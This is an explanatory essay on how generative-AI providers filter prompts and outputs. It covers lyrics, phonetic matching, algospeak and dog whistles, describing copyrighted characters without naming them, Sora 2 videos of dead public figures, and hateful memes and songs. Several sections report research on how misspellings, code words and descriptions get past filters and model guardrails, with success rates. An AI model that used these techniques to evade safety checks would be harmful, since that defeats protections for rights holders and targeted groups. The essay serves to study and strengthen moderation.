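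Lyrics filters can also look for partial matches. A verse of 40 words contains 36 overlapping runs of five words. Changing one word changes at most five of those runs, so a verse with four misspelled words still shares at least 16 runs with the original. Musixmatch, a lyrics database company, launched a service called Sentinel in March 2026. The company claims Sentinel can detect even partial use of copyrighted lyrics within milliseconds, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Musixmatch launches Sentinel service*.

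In *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*, Suno's chief executive says the company now uses Musixmatch and an audio-matching company, Audible Magic, to screen lyrics and uploaded recordings (Shulman, 2026). Shulman also says that Suno replaces artists' names in prompts with descriptions of musical style, but doesn't say how well either check handles misspellings. Partial matching also needs an original to compare with, so it can't detect newly written hateful lyrics.

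### Matching by sound

Phonetic matching gives words that sound alike the same code. The best-known method, Soundex, dates from 1918, and genealogists use it to find surnames that clerks spelled in different ways. Soundex keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and "h", "w" and "y", and turns the remaining consonants into digits, with similar sounds sharing a digit. Neighbouring consonants with the same digit are coded once. The code stops after three digits, and shorter codes get zeros at the end. "Mater", "mator" and "motor" all become M360. "Pikachu" and "Pickachoo" both become P220, but so do "pages" and "physics".

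Such collisions are unavoidable because Soundex has so few codes. Each of the 26 initial letters can be followed by 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 combinations of up to three digits, which makes 6,734 codes. Even if the 42,000 words of an average vocabulary were spread evenly, each code would cover more than six words. A list with thousands of entries would therefore block a large part of the language.

More precise systems convert the whole text into phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. A filter could then recognise "Pikachu" in "peek a chew". But speech has no reliable gaps between words, so the filter would also find "Elsa" in "nobody else around", an innocent phrase that could appear in many songs. This is the Scunthorpe problem with sounds instead of letters. *Bob's Confetti* (Roh, Novack and colleagues, 2025) found that sound-alike lyrics could still make a model reproduce well-known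 songs, and that a simple check combining sound with meaning failed to distinguish them from other lyrics.

### Transcribing the finished song

The provider could instead let the model generate the song, transcribe the vocals with speech recognition, and check the transcript. This handles every spelling of the same sound. "Peek a chew" and its variants should all be transcribed as "Pikachu" if the recogniser has the name in its vocabulary.

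Singing is harder to transcribe than ordinary speech, because instruments cover the voice and singers stretch or blur words. In *Double Entendre*, Frohmann, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues note that someone starting from a recording does not, in practice, have clean, accurate lyrics. Both that paper and *AI-Generated Song Detection via Lyrics Transcripts* (2025) aimed to detect AI-written lyrics, so neither measures how well a transcript exposes forbidden words. The two tasks probably differ in difficulty, because a detector of AI writing can use the whole text and tolerate some errors, while a keyword filter fails if the transcript gets one crucial word wrong. Speech recognisers also use context to pick likely words, so they may replace a rare slur with a common word that sounds similar.

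Choruses make this easier, since they repeat the same words. If the recogniser has a 60% chance of catching a word each time and the word occurs four times, it has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.4⁴) of catching it at least once. The real figure would be lower, because a singer who blurs a word once is likely to blur it again.

The generator's provider also has the lyrics the user typed, so it can compare them with the transcript and look closely at places where they differ. Most differences will be transcription errors, but a change from "peek a chew" to "Pikachu" deserves attention. A third party with only the recording can't make this comparison.

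Transcription costs more than reading the lyrics, and it happens after the provider has paid to generate the song. A service could reserve it for songs that users want to publish or download, or for lyrics with many unusual spellings. It would still miss coded language, because the transcript would contain the same innocent-looking phrases.

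## Coded language

Coded language replaces a blocked word with a different one, whereas a misspelling such as "p1kachu" only alters it. Suppose some Pokémon fans agree to call Pikachu "custard" so that their requests are no longer blocked. A filter can normalise the text, correct its spelling and match it by sound, but it will still find only an ordinary English word.

### Who is meant to understand

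Euphemisms, algospeak and dog whistles all substitute one expression for another. They differ mainly in who the speaker wants to hide the meaning from.

A euphemism such as "passed away" keeps nobody out. The speaker wants to be polite and expects every listener to know the meaning.

Algospeak is wording altered so that people will understand it but automated moderation will miss it. *Stronger Together* (2025) gives the example of "unalive", which social media users write instead of "kill", "dead" or "suicide". Fillies, Robertson and Hancock point out in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) that algospeak reverses the usual purpose of a secret code, which is to keep other people from understanding it.

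A dog whistle has an innocent meaning for most people and a second meaning for an in-group. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn et al., 2023) catalogs 340 of them, mostly from American politics. Many are hateful, but some are not. For example, "wonder-working power" signals to Evangelical Christians that the speaker is one of them, while other listeners hear nothing special. If someone objects to the in-group meaning, the speaker can claim to have intended only the innocent one.

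| | Who should understand | Who or what should not |
|---|---|---|
| Euphemism | Everyone | Nobody |
| Algospeak | Any human reader | Automated moderation |
| Dog whistle | The in-group | Other people, and often automated moderation too |

Algospeak has to make sense to strangers, so a human moderator can usually read it, while a dog whistle may get past the moderator as well as the filter. The categories overlap, since the same disguise can both evade a filter and hide the meaning from outsiders. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) notes that some TikTok users alter words so that only certain people will understand them.

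### The life of a code word

Users often adopt code words after a platform removes a post for a reason that seems unfair. In 2022, researchers interviewed 19 TikTok creators, nine of whom said they had learned by trial and error which subjects they could post about without consequences. Others studied the rules or watched what other creators did. One creator, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said that TikTok had removed a video for harassment or bullying because it contained the word "harassment". The creator found that such videos stayed up if they disguised the word. The researchers chose these creators because they used algospeak, and the creators could only guess how TikTok's system worked, so the interviews are better evidence of why creators use code words than of how the filter works.

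*New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces Chinese code words to online communities, entertainment, public events and folk culture. Other people then see a term, work out what it means and start using it.

The more people know a code, the more likely one of them is to reveal it. Suppose each person who learns it has a one in 1,000 chance of explaining it in public or reporting it to the platform. The probability that the code stays secret among n people is 0.999ⁿ, which is 90% for 100 people, 37% for 1,000 and 0.7% for 5,000. Real people don't act independently, but the calculation suggests why algospeak meant for millions can't stay secret for long, while a small group's dog whistle might.

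TikTok was evidently filtering some algospeak by June 2022, when searches for three of 70 well-known terms returned reminders of the rules or crisis helpline numbers instead of videos. Several creators noticed that the system had started detecting their terms, and they switched to new words, emojis or gestures. Substitutes for a single topic therefore accumulate. The 70 terms included "panini", "panorama", "panda express" and "Backstreet Boys reunion tour" for the COVID-19 pandemic, though humour as well as moderation probably explains some of these.

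Some codes last longer, because people have little reason to replace one that still works. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful teenage videos from the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai and found 13 types of coded term, which it describes as stable and widely recognised among users.

Publicity can also stop a dog whistle from working. In the 1988 US presidential campaign, George Bush ran a television advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man convicted of crimes committed while on leave from prison. Critics soon called the advertisement racist, and Horton's name no longer worked as a dog whistle. Mendelsohn and colleagues tracked which members of Congress used the name in speeches. In 1988 these members were extremely conservative on average, but the average soon became more liberal, presumably because opponents were using the name to criticise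 the advertisement.

### When the code is an ordinary word

A moderator who learns that users write "custard" to mean Pikachu can add the word to the blocklist, but the filter will then block every use of it. The share of blocks that are mistaken therefore equals the share of uses that are innocent. If an image generator receives 1,000 requests a day for custard and 100 of them mean Pikachu, 90% of the blocks are mistaken.

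As evaders stop using a blocked word, a larger share of the requests it blocks are innocent. If 90 of the 100 coded requests a day move to another word, the filter still blocks the 900 from people who want pictures of dessert. It now blocks 910 requests a day, about 99% of them innocent. Unless somebody regularly removes old entries, the list fills up with ordinary words that hardly any evader still uses.

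Many coded terms are ordinary words. TikTok users have written "accountant" for "sex worker" and "cornucopia" for "homophobia". Cui and colleagues explain that "Android" has become an insult in Chinese for people the speaker considers low-status or tasteless. The glossary compiled by Mendelsohn and colleagues includes "the Federal Reserve", which nearly everyone uses to mean the American central bank. They warn that the innocent meaning may be more common for most of their entries.

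Bans on ordinary words affect some people more than others. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* reports that TikTok users have worried that even "lesbian" might get a video suppressed. The anthropologist Kendra Calhoun calls the resulting avoidance of such words "linguistic self-censorship". In an interview with Diana Yates of the University of Illinois, Calhoun said that TikTok's practices fall disproportionately on people who are already marginalised. Over-blocking creates a feedback loop because it leads people who have broken no rule to adopt codes, which then make more ordinary words look suspicious.

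Cui and colleagues argue that a moderator should treat a new term as harmful only once its harmful meaning has settled. Their test is whether that meaning appears on the first page of web search results. This seems a sensible guard against hasty bans, but it misses codes while they are new and never catches those that nobody discusses in public.

A word with a known coded meaning can still be used in its ordinary sense, as when "Android" refers to a phone. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) provides a large collection of examples of dog whistles in context to help train models to tell the two senses apart.

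### The trade-off between hiding and being understood

Coded language is meant to escape moderation but still make sense to readers, and these aims conflict. Fillies and colleagues measured the conflict using misinformation about COVID-19. They wrote 20 false sentences of 10 to 15 words and confirmed that the language model GPT-4o classified all of them as misinformation. GPT-4o also picked out the six words in each sentence that contributed most to its classification.

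A researcher then altered these words step by step, starting with the most important. This produced five levels of alteration, from about 10% of the sentence to about 50%, so each level adds roughly one word. The researcher repeated the process with seven strategies:

- spellings that form no real word
- spellings that form a different word
- abbreviations
- emojis and other pictures
- paraphrases
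- code words, meaning existing words used in a new sense
- words that sound similar

Twenty sentences, five levels and seven strategies make 700 items.

Seven language models took two tests. In the detection test, each model judged three times whether a statement contained misinformation, and the majority verdict counted. In the comprehension test, each model had to reconstruct the altered words, and an answer counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

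Fillies and colleagues describe the results with a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from nearly 1 to nearly 0:

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here d is the level of alteration, U(d) is the share of readers who still understand, and α determines how steeply the curve falls. When d equals the midpoint β, the exponent is zero, so U is one half. The share of statements that a model still detects follows a curve of the same shape, with its own α and β.

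For GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, the detection midpoint was about 2.7 for code words and 4.4 for paraphrases. In other words, half the statements passed as harmless after about 2.7 code words, but it took 4.4 paraphrased words to have the same effect. Putting the fitted values into the formula gives the share of statements still caught at each level:

| Words altered | Code words | Paraphrases |
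|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 88% |
| 3 | 39% | 77% |
| 4 | 13% | 59% |
| 5 | 3% | 39% |

The curves smooth the data a little. With four code words, for instance, GPT-4o-mini actually caught 20% of the statements.

Misspellings were much less effective at evading detection. When the altered spellings formed no real word, the model still caught over 80% of the statements at the highest level. Fillies and colleagues expected this because language models recognize common substitutions such as "3" for "e". Detection hardly fell, so these results barely follow the logistic curve.

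The exact figure for code words is uncertain because an appendix to the paper lists GPT-4o-mini's midpoint as 3.7 instead of 2.7, with no explanation. The midpoints for the other six models were between 1.7 and 2.7, so the broader finding doesn't depend on which number is right.

Surprisingly, two of the more capable models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, had the lowest midpoints. One possible reason is that replacing "mask" with "teapot" makes a false claim about masks merely odd, so a model that takes the sentence literally has no misinformation to flag.

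Code words hid the meaning from the models too. GPT-4o-mini correctly reconstructed a single unfamiliar code word only about 40% of the time, and its comprehension midpoint was 0.85, far below its detection midpoint. If D(d) is the share of statements detected, the best level for an evader is the one that maximises

U(d) × (1 − D(d))

With one code word, this is roughly 0.4 × 0.07, or 3%. With two, it is close to zero because the model recovers almost none of the words. A fresh code word is therefore nearly useless if the reader has no more information than the moderation system. Codes work when readers share extra knowledge, which raises β for them without changing the detection curve.

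In 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, detection fell significantly as alteration increased. Comprehension also fell significantly in 33 of the 49.

The precise midpoints are less certain. The study covers one topic in one language, and each curve has only six points, including the unaltered sentences. A researcher made the items by hand, so no community had used these codes. Most importantly, models took the comprehension test instead of people. Members of a group would recover their own code words far more often than 40% of the time, and strangers might do worse than the models. The 700 items were all misinformation, so the study did not measure how many innocent statements each model would have flagged.

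### How well models recognise new codes

Older moderation tools do badly with coded language. Mendelsohn and colleagues put different names for the same groups into 237 hateful sentence templates and scored the 7,665 sentences with Perspective, a classifier from Google. Sentences with dog whistles scored lower on average than sentences that named the groups openly, even though the templates were the same.

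Language models recognise more, as Cui and colleagues found with 490 harmful Chinese sentences containing new code words:

| System | Harmful sentences caught |
|---|---|
| Baidu moderation service | 0% |
| Perspective | 6% |
| Tencent moderation service | 17% |
| Two Alibaba Cloud moderation services | 21% and 26% |
| GPT-4o | 56% |
| Qwen3-Max | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% |
| SeTox | 93% |

SeTox, the researchers' own system, is a small language model trained to look up suspicious terms on the web before classifying a text. Training accounted for most of its improvement. The untrained model caught 62%, training without search raised this to 88%, and adding search raised it to 93%. Search helped most with terms missing from the original model's knowledge, raising detection from 85% to 94%.

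The accuracy figures imply that SeTox wrongly flagged only 2 of the 134 harmless sentences in the test. That is impressive, but those sentences seem to have contained harmless slang, such as "yyds" for "forever the best". A harder test would include coded terms used literally, as when people discuss their Android phones.

Newer models generally did better in this comparison, probably in part because they were trained on more recent text. Even a harmless new word can change how an older model classifies a sentence. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) replaced a familiar word in each of 341 sentences with a new one of the same meaning. In more than 10% of cases, six of the 20 models they tested switched between classifying the sentence as hateful and not hateful. Existing words can also gain new meanings. "Gammon", for example, used to mean only ham but has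 become a political insult in Britain, and a model trained mostly on the older sense may miss the newer one.

Platforms' own classifiers have the same problem. In *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decisions to leave up two posts that used emojis in racist attacks. CyberWell (2026), which monitors online antisemitism, welcomed the decision that February. The Board told Meta to audit the training data for its automated systems and keep adding recent examples to it. Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* lists this recommendation as "Implementing in Full".

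A moderator can also give a model more context instead of retraining it, which takes time. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to define in-group words from a misogynist forum. It got 44.7% right when given only the word and an explanation of what in-group language is, and 90.3% right when given fuller instructions and ten posts that used the word.

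Defining a coded word is easier than spotting one. When the models had to decide whether a word was in-group language, example posts helped them find more of the real codes but also led them to flag more ordinary words. The best model's F1 score, which penalises both missed codes and false flags, was 80.0% on the misogynist forum and 64.4% on a white supremacist one. Part of the gap probably arises because users of the misogynist forum build new words from the same few parts, so a model that has learned those parts can use them to identify new words.

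Whether a model recognizes coded language also depends on how the prompt is worded. When Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3, a much older model, what various dog whistles meant, it gave the hidden meaning in only 8.5% of its answers. The figure rose to 54.3% when the prompt defined "dog whistle" and mentioned that the meaning was secret. A moderation prompt that asks only whether a text is offensive may therefore miss codes that the same model could explain if given a hint.

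### Codes in prompts

Readers can understand a coded post if they know the code, but a coded prompt only works if the generator produces the intended image. If fans on a forum use "custard" as a code word and ask for "custard riding a skateboard", a model that has never encountered their code will produce a picture of dessert, even if everyone on the forum knows what the word means.

Language models often fail to define recent words. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested 21 of them on new Korean words. The commercial models correctly defined an average of 34.7% of the words that had appeared before their training data ended, but only 11.1% of later ones. A single example sentence raised the second figure to 31.2%. The tested words were mostly harmless and new in form. Old words with secret meanings may be harder, because the model already has a plausible reading of them.

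If the generator can interpret the code unaided, the provider can check prompts with a model that can do the same. If the user has to explain the code, the check can use that explanation too. The provider can lose this advantage by using a smaller or older model for the check than for the generator, or by checking only the latest message when the explanation came earlier in the conversation.

The provider can also check the output. A generator that interprets "custard" as Pikachu will draw Pikachu, and an output check that recognises Pikachu can catch the picture without a list of code words. Suppose the prompt check misses 90% of requests that use a new code, the generator interprets 30% of those correctly, and the output check misses 10% of the resulting pictures. Then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 2.7%, of the coded requests succeed. The real figure could be higher if the same requests tend to defeat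 both checks. A social network has no equivalent of this second check, because it publishes a coded post without turning it into what the code refers to.

Some outputs stay coded too, such as song lyrics, or a slogan in which a text generator includes a dog whistle because the user asked for that phrase. The generator doesn't need to detect the code, since the intended audience will understand it. Checking the output is then as difficult as checking the prompt, because the provider has to recognise the code itself.

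## Descriptions, historical allusions and memes

When a filter blocks "Pikachu", users can instead ask for a chubby yellow cartoon mouse with red cheeks and a tail like a lightning bolt. The request contains only harmless words and no code that the generator would have to recognize. Some people write such requests without trying to evade the filter, since someone who asks for a video game plumber may want any plumber rather than Mario specifically.

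### Characters without their names

Misspelling names was a side test for He and colleagues, who mainly wanted to know how easily people can get a generator to produce copyrighted characters without naming them. The 50 characters they tested belong to 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Disney, Nintendo and DreamWorks. A Chinese court had already held an image service liable for pictures of the superhero Ultraman.

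They scored each test with two numbers. The first, DETECT, counts recognisable characters:

DETECT = d₁ + d₂ + … + d₅₀

Here d₁ is 1 if the vision model GPT-4V recognises the first character in the picture made for it, and 0 if not. The researchers checked GPT-4V by labelling 200 pictures themselves, and GPT-4V's labels matched their majority label on 82.5% of the pictures.

A generator could get a perfect DETECT score of zero by drawing nothing but static. The second number, CONS, therefore measures whether users still get roughly what they wanted:

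CONS = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₅₀) / 50

Each p is another model's estimate of the probability that the picture shows the general subject, such as "a cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse.

Playground v2.5, the open model they studied most closely, drew about 60% of the characters when given their names and about 48% when given a 60-word description without the name. The researchers had GPT-4 write 100 descriptions of each character and ranked them by how close they were to the character's name in the generator's internal representation of text. The closest descriptions produced 24 characters and the most distant produced 16, so the 48% probably reflects well-chosen descriptions rather than typical ones.

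Even the two words "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. DALL·E 3 refused prompts that named a character but still drew recognisable characters from some descriptions.

### Why a plumber turns into Mario

An image generator learns from captioned pictures, so it associates each word with whatever tends to appear in the pictures whose captions use it. Two ordinary words can identify a character almost as well as the name does, because hardly any other picture fits both. Suppose 100,000 captions in the training data contain "plumber" and a million contain "videogame", and Mario appears in 2% of the pictures for each word. If 2,000 captions contain both words and 1,900 of their pictures show Mario, he appears in 95% of the pictures for the pair.

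He and colleagues found evidence for this by ranking 50 candidate words for each character according to how often they appeared alongside the name in different collections of text. The most effective ranking came from LAION-2B, a collection of image captions. Collections without pictures, such as C4, gave worse rankings. Using five words from each character's LAION ranking produced about 20 characters, nearly as many as using a 60-word description. This is only a correlation, since nobody retrained the model on different captions, but we would expect it if the captions create the associations.

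A blocklist can't solve this problem, because it would have to include "plumber", and there are far too many pairs of words to list.

### Rewriting the prompt and steering the picture

Providers that use a language model to rewrite prompts want a request for Mario to produce a plumber who isn't recognisable as Mario. When He and colleagues imitated DALL·E's rewriting step and requested characters by name, the number of recognisable characters fell from 30 to 14. CONS, which measures how well the images match the user's request, rose slightly from 0.75 to 0.80, probably because the rewritten prompts contained more detail.

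That detail also helps explain the 14 failures. One rewritten prompt for Mario left out the name but kept the bushy moustache, the red cap and the blue overalls. On average, the rewrites that failed contained 0.67 of the five words most closely tied to the character in LAION captions, compared with 0.39 for those that succeeded.

A negative prompt tells the generator what to avoid. Many image generators start from random noise and remove some of it at each step, guided by a prediction of what the picture should look like. With a negative prompt, the generator makes two predictions and combines them:

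combined = w × (prediction from prompt) − (w − 1) × (prediction from negative prompt)

The number w sets how strongly the prompts steer the picture. He and colleagues used 3 for Playground. Suppose the rewritten prompt pushes the picture towards a red cap with a strength of 1, and so does the negative prompt "Mario". The combined push is 3 − 2 = 1. If only the rewritten prompt pushes towards a wrench, also with a strength of 1, the combined push is 3 − 0 = 3, so the cap fades and the wrench stays.

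Negative prompts were much less effective when the main prompt still contained the character's name. Even the strongest negative prompt, which listed the name and ten associated words, left about 21 recognisable characters. Combining it with rewriting left about 4, with a CONS of 0.81. The same combination left between 2 and 5 characters on each of three other open image models. It was less effective on VideoFusion, a video generator, where it reduced the count from 28 to 11.

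Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, tested the same 50 characters with people as judges. The authors work for Munich Re, a company that insures insurers. Here are the shares of characters that remained recognisable in the two studies, with only the character's name as the negative prompt:

| Method | Playground v2.5 (He and colleagues) | Stable Diffusion 2 (Sarna and colleagues) | Stable Diffusion 3 (Sarna and colleagues) | PixArt (Sarna and colleagues) |
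|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the prompt | 61% | 68% | 78% | 66% |
| Rewritten prompt | 29% | 12% | 38% | 32% |
| Name, with negative prompt | 47% | 12% | 16% | 44% |
| Rewritten, with negative prompt | 15% | 4% | 10% | 10% |

The combination worked best on all four models, although the judges and the rewriting methods differed. Sarna and colleagues also tried just telling the generator to invent an original character. This reduced Stable Diffusion 2's rate from 68% to 6%, but Stable Diffusion 3's only from 78% to 72%. Pikachu stayed recognisable even in new clothes and partly different colours.

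Negative prompts can also spoil the picture. When both prompts contained the character's name, Stable Diffusion 3 sometimes drew only an empty background. This may be because, under the formula, most of what two nearly identical prompts have in common cancels out, and the generator exaggerates whatever small difference is left.

The provider also has to know which name to put in the negative prompt, even when the user gives only a description. He et al. tested two ways to find out, using 200 character descriptions and 200 ordinary prompts. Asking a language model whether the text resembled a copyrighted character caught 94% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the ordinary prompts. Searching a database of descriptions for similar entries did slightly worse.

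If one request in 100 describes a character, 10,000 requests would produce about 94 correct flags and 330 mistaken ones. The mistaken flags would be a serious problem if each led to a refusal, but here a flag only adds a negative prompt. A user who wanted an ordinary plumber still gets one, without a red cap.

### A newer test of 14 image generators

All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 generators in March 2026, 11 of them commercial. Its 1,809 prompts covered 201 characters, celebrities and logos. On average, about 50% of the prompts that named the subject produced a recognisable image of it, compared with 27 to 28% of those that only described it.

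The second figure is well below the 48% that He and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that generators have improved. Hoag and colleagues had a small language model write the descriptions, and some were poor. One gave Wonder Woman golden hair, and another, of Daniel Craig, would fit many other actors. Celebrities were also much less likely to appear than characters or logos.

Runway's Gen-4 Image and two Amazon models refused about 80% of the prompts with names, and most of the ones they accepted were for logos. Stability AI's three commercial models refused about 1% of all prompts, and the three open models refused none. On the three strictest services, prompts with descriptions produced recognisable material about as often as prompts with names. Their name checks seem to have removed the advantage of typing the name, but descriptions still worked some of the time.

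Famous subjects appeared 1.7 times as often as less famous ones, though services refused them only 1.2 times as often. This fits the training-caption explanation, since famous characters appear in more captions. However, the model that judged the pictures probably also recognises famous subjects more easily. It was right on only 68% of a separate set of labelled pictures, so the exact appearance rates are uncertain. The refusal rates are more reliable because they come from the services' own error messages. The researchers work at Sony, which owns famous characters and so has an interest in the subject. OpenAI's two entries, DALL·E 3 and GPT Image 1, are older than ChatGPT Images 2.5.

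Checking the generated images could catch what the name checks miss, but the check has to distinguish characters from look-alikes. In one set-up in *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025), a model caught 90% of the pictures of Spider-Man, but only 40% of the pictures it flagged as Spider-Man showed him. For Mario, 65% of the flags were correct.

Correctly identifying a character may not be enough to determine whether an image breaks the rules, because the owner can permit its use. Disney had agreed with OpenAI to license more than 200 characters for AI video, but the deal ended when OpenAI decided to close Sora, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Whether a picture of one of those characters broke the rules would have depended on the terms of a contract, which a classifier cannot infer from the picture.

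### Harm that depends on what the viewer knows

Some pictures are offensive only to viewers who recognise a date, a place, a pose or a symbol. Suppose a user asks for a cartoon bear standing at the bow of a ship with its arms spread wide, beside a cake iced with "14 April". To a small child it looks like a birthday party at sea, but an adult may recognise the pose from the film *Titanic* and remember that the ship hit an iceberg on 14 April 1912, which turns the picture into a joke about some 1,500 deaths. A label reading "North Atlantic" or the shipping line's red flag with a white star could replace the date. Few people would mind this joke now, but a similar one about a recent massacre would break many services' rules.

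No single element gives the joke away. Suppose that for every 10,000 innocent requests for a cake with a date on it, there is one *Titanic* joke. If all dates are equally common, about 27 of the innocent cakes say "14 April". Suppose also that one innocent cake in 200 comes with a ship:

| What the check looks for | Innocent requests that match | Share of matches that are jokes |
|---|---|---|
| "14 April" | 27 | 4% |
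| A ship | 50 | 2% |
| Both | 0.14 | 88% |

A check that considers the elements together can therefore do far better than a list of dates. But it needs to connect this date with ships, and a person would have to write thousands of such rules. Language models can often make the connection without them because they have learned a lot of history from their training text. But they can't tell from the picture whether the user is mocking the dead or designing a poster for a maritime museum.

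### Dead public figures in Sora 2

When OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, it said the tool would not make videos of public figures from text prompts. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) reports that users still made videos of dead public figures, among them John F. Kennedy, Princess Diana, Kurt Cobain and many others. Some were gentle, such as one described by MPR News (2025) in which the children's television presenter Fred Rogers welcomes the rapper Tupac Shakur to his neighbourhood. Others showed the civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store or speeding away from the police.

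The video of King running out of a shop with stolen groceries is insulting because viewers recognise him, know what he stood for, and know the racist stereotype about Black men and crime. Without that context, the scene could come from any comedy, and a classifier that looks for gore, nudity or slurs would not flag it.

OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that some deceptive content is "highly contextual" and hard for classifiers to detect. In its own tests, the safeguards scored 96.8% at blocking extremist or hateful content and 99.1% at letting harmless content through. Those scores measure how well the system followed OpenAI's rules, so even a perfect classifier would have allowed comic videos of dead celebrities if the rules allowed them.

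Families soon objected. Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) reported on 8 October that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could now ask OpenAI to block their likenesses, though OpenAI didn't say what "recently" meant.

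The second change came on 16 October, when OpenAI and King's estate announced a pause on videos of King while the company strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. According to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. following a request*, other estates could ask for the same treatment, apparently without having to show that the death was recent. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) notes in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* that it was still unclear who counted as a historical figure and whether each family would have to make its own request.

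This kind of opt-out leaves families to discover the problem themselves. Kelly Carlin-McCall, the comedian George Carlin's daughter, said she was getting daily emails about AI videos of her father. The opt-out also doesn't protect people whose estates no longer exist. In California, heirs control the use of a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death, so nobody has a legal right there to object on behalf of someone who died in 1900. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article from the University of Miami's law review, criticises OpenAI for continuing to allow videos of other dead celebrities.

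Blocking one person completely is easier than enforcing a rule against disrespect. The provider can look for the name in the prompt and for the face and voice in the video, without having to interpret the scene. But this also blocks respectful videos of King.

By March 2026, OpenAI was describing a broader approach in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). The company said it took measures to block depictions of public figures unless they had consented through a special feature, and that it checked prompts, several frames of each video, and audio transcripts. OpenAI closed the app a month later, so there is little evidence of how well these measures worked.

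### How a meme carries its message

A meme is a picture, phrase or format that people copy and adapt. In one famous format, people label the three figures in a photograph of a man who turns to stare at a passing woman while his girlfriend glares at him. If the man is "me", the passing woman is "a new video game" and the girlfriend is "homework", readers who know the format understand that the author is neglecting homework to play. A filter that checks only the text of the labels finds three harmless phrases. People can express contempt for a group in the same way.

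If anyone objects to a meme, its joking tone lets the author claim that it was ironic, much as the user of a dog whistle can claim the innocent meaning. Sometimes the claim is true, and a moderator who sees only one meme may be unable to tell.

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) introduced a benchmark of more than 10,000 memes that tests whether a system can combine picture and text. Researchers at Facebook took hateful memes and changed as little as possible, either the picture or the caption, until the meme was harmless. They called the harmless versions "benign confounders". The idea also works with a rude joke:

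| Caption | Picture | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody sings like you" | A nightingale | A compliment |
| "Nobody sings like you" | A howling cat | An insult |
| "A cat on a wall" | A howling cat | A description |

A system that uses only the caption has to give the first two memes the same label, so it gets one wrong. A system that uses only the picture has the same problem with the last two. In the benchmark's standard test sets, confounders made up 40% of the memes, and another 40% were hateful only when picture and text were combined. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) found that most of the hateful memes became harmless when the caption simply described the picture.

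The early results were poor. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020) gives the best accuracy at the time as 64.73%, compared with about 50% for guessing and about 85% for people.

Models have since become good at this benchmark, but the skill doesn't transfer well. In *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) built a new test from 500 memes, with ten versions of each that differ only in the group the meme is about. They sorted the memes into 25 types, such as visual metaphors and disguised slurs. Five types are harmless, including replies that argue against hate.

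On this test, open models without extra training had a macro-F1 score of 46 to 47%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes. A coin toss would be expected to score about 49%, averaging about 57% on the hateful memes, which make up two-thirds of the test, and 40% on the harmless ones. Models trained on the older benchmarks also fell to nearly random performance.

Bhaskar and colleagues then used 500 of the new memes to learn small adjustments to the models' internal calculations, which raised the score to between 72 and 75%. The models apparently had much of the necessary knowledge already, although they may also have learned the habits of the four researchers who made all the memes. The open models had only 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the OpenAI models were also small "mini" versions, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do much better.

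A user can generate a picture of a howling cat, then turn it into an insult by adding a caption in an ordinary image editor. The generator's provider never sees the caption, so only the social network where the user posts the meme can check the picture and caption together.

### Hateful songs in familiar styles

In *Melodies of Malice*, Lopes (2024) studied discussions on the anonymous forum 4chan, where far-right users were making propaganda songs with Suno and Udio. Most used text generators to write the lyrics, and some gave the generators hateful memes as inspiration, taken from a shared archive of more than 170,000 images.

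They often posted the same lyrics in several styles, such as rock, country, pop and classical, so that people could hear the message in music they already liked. Far-right music had previously belonged mostly to niche genres. A cheerful banjo tune can also make cruel lyrics sound like comedy, which lets the author claim to be joking, as with an ironic meme. A check on musical style would not flag these songs, and neither would a word filter if the lyrics contained no listed terms.

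The users hoped to reach people outside the forum. They discussed how to make YouTube, TikTok and other platforms recommend their songs, and celebrated when their material spread there. Lopes found thousands of posts in several languages, but didn't estimate how many people heard the songs or what share of attempts the generators blocked. Lopes says automated checks and account bans were significant obstacles. The article also mentions reports that Suno songs in Facebook groups may have contributed to far-right violence in Britain in 2024, but their circulation in those groups is weak evidence that they caused anyone to act.

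Extremists use image generators in similar ways. CyberWell's collection of antisemitic items included AI-generated memes and videos as well as songs.

### Satire, teaching and remembrance

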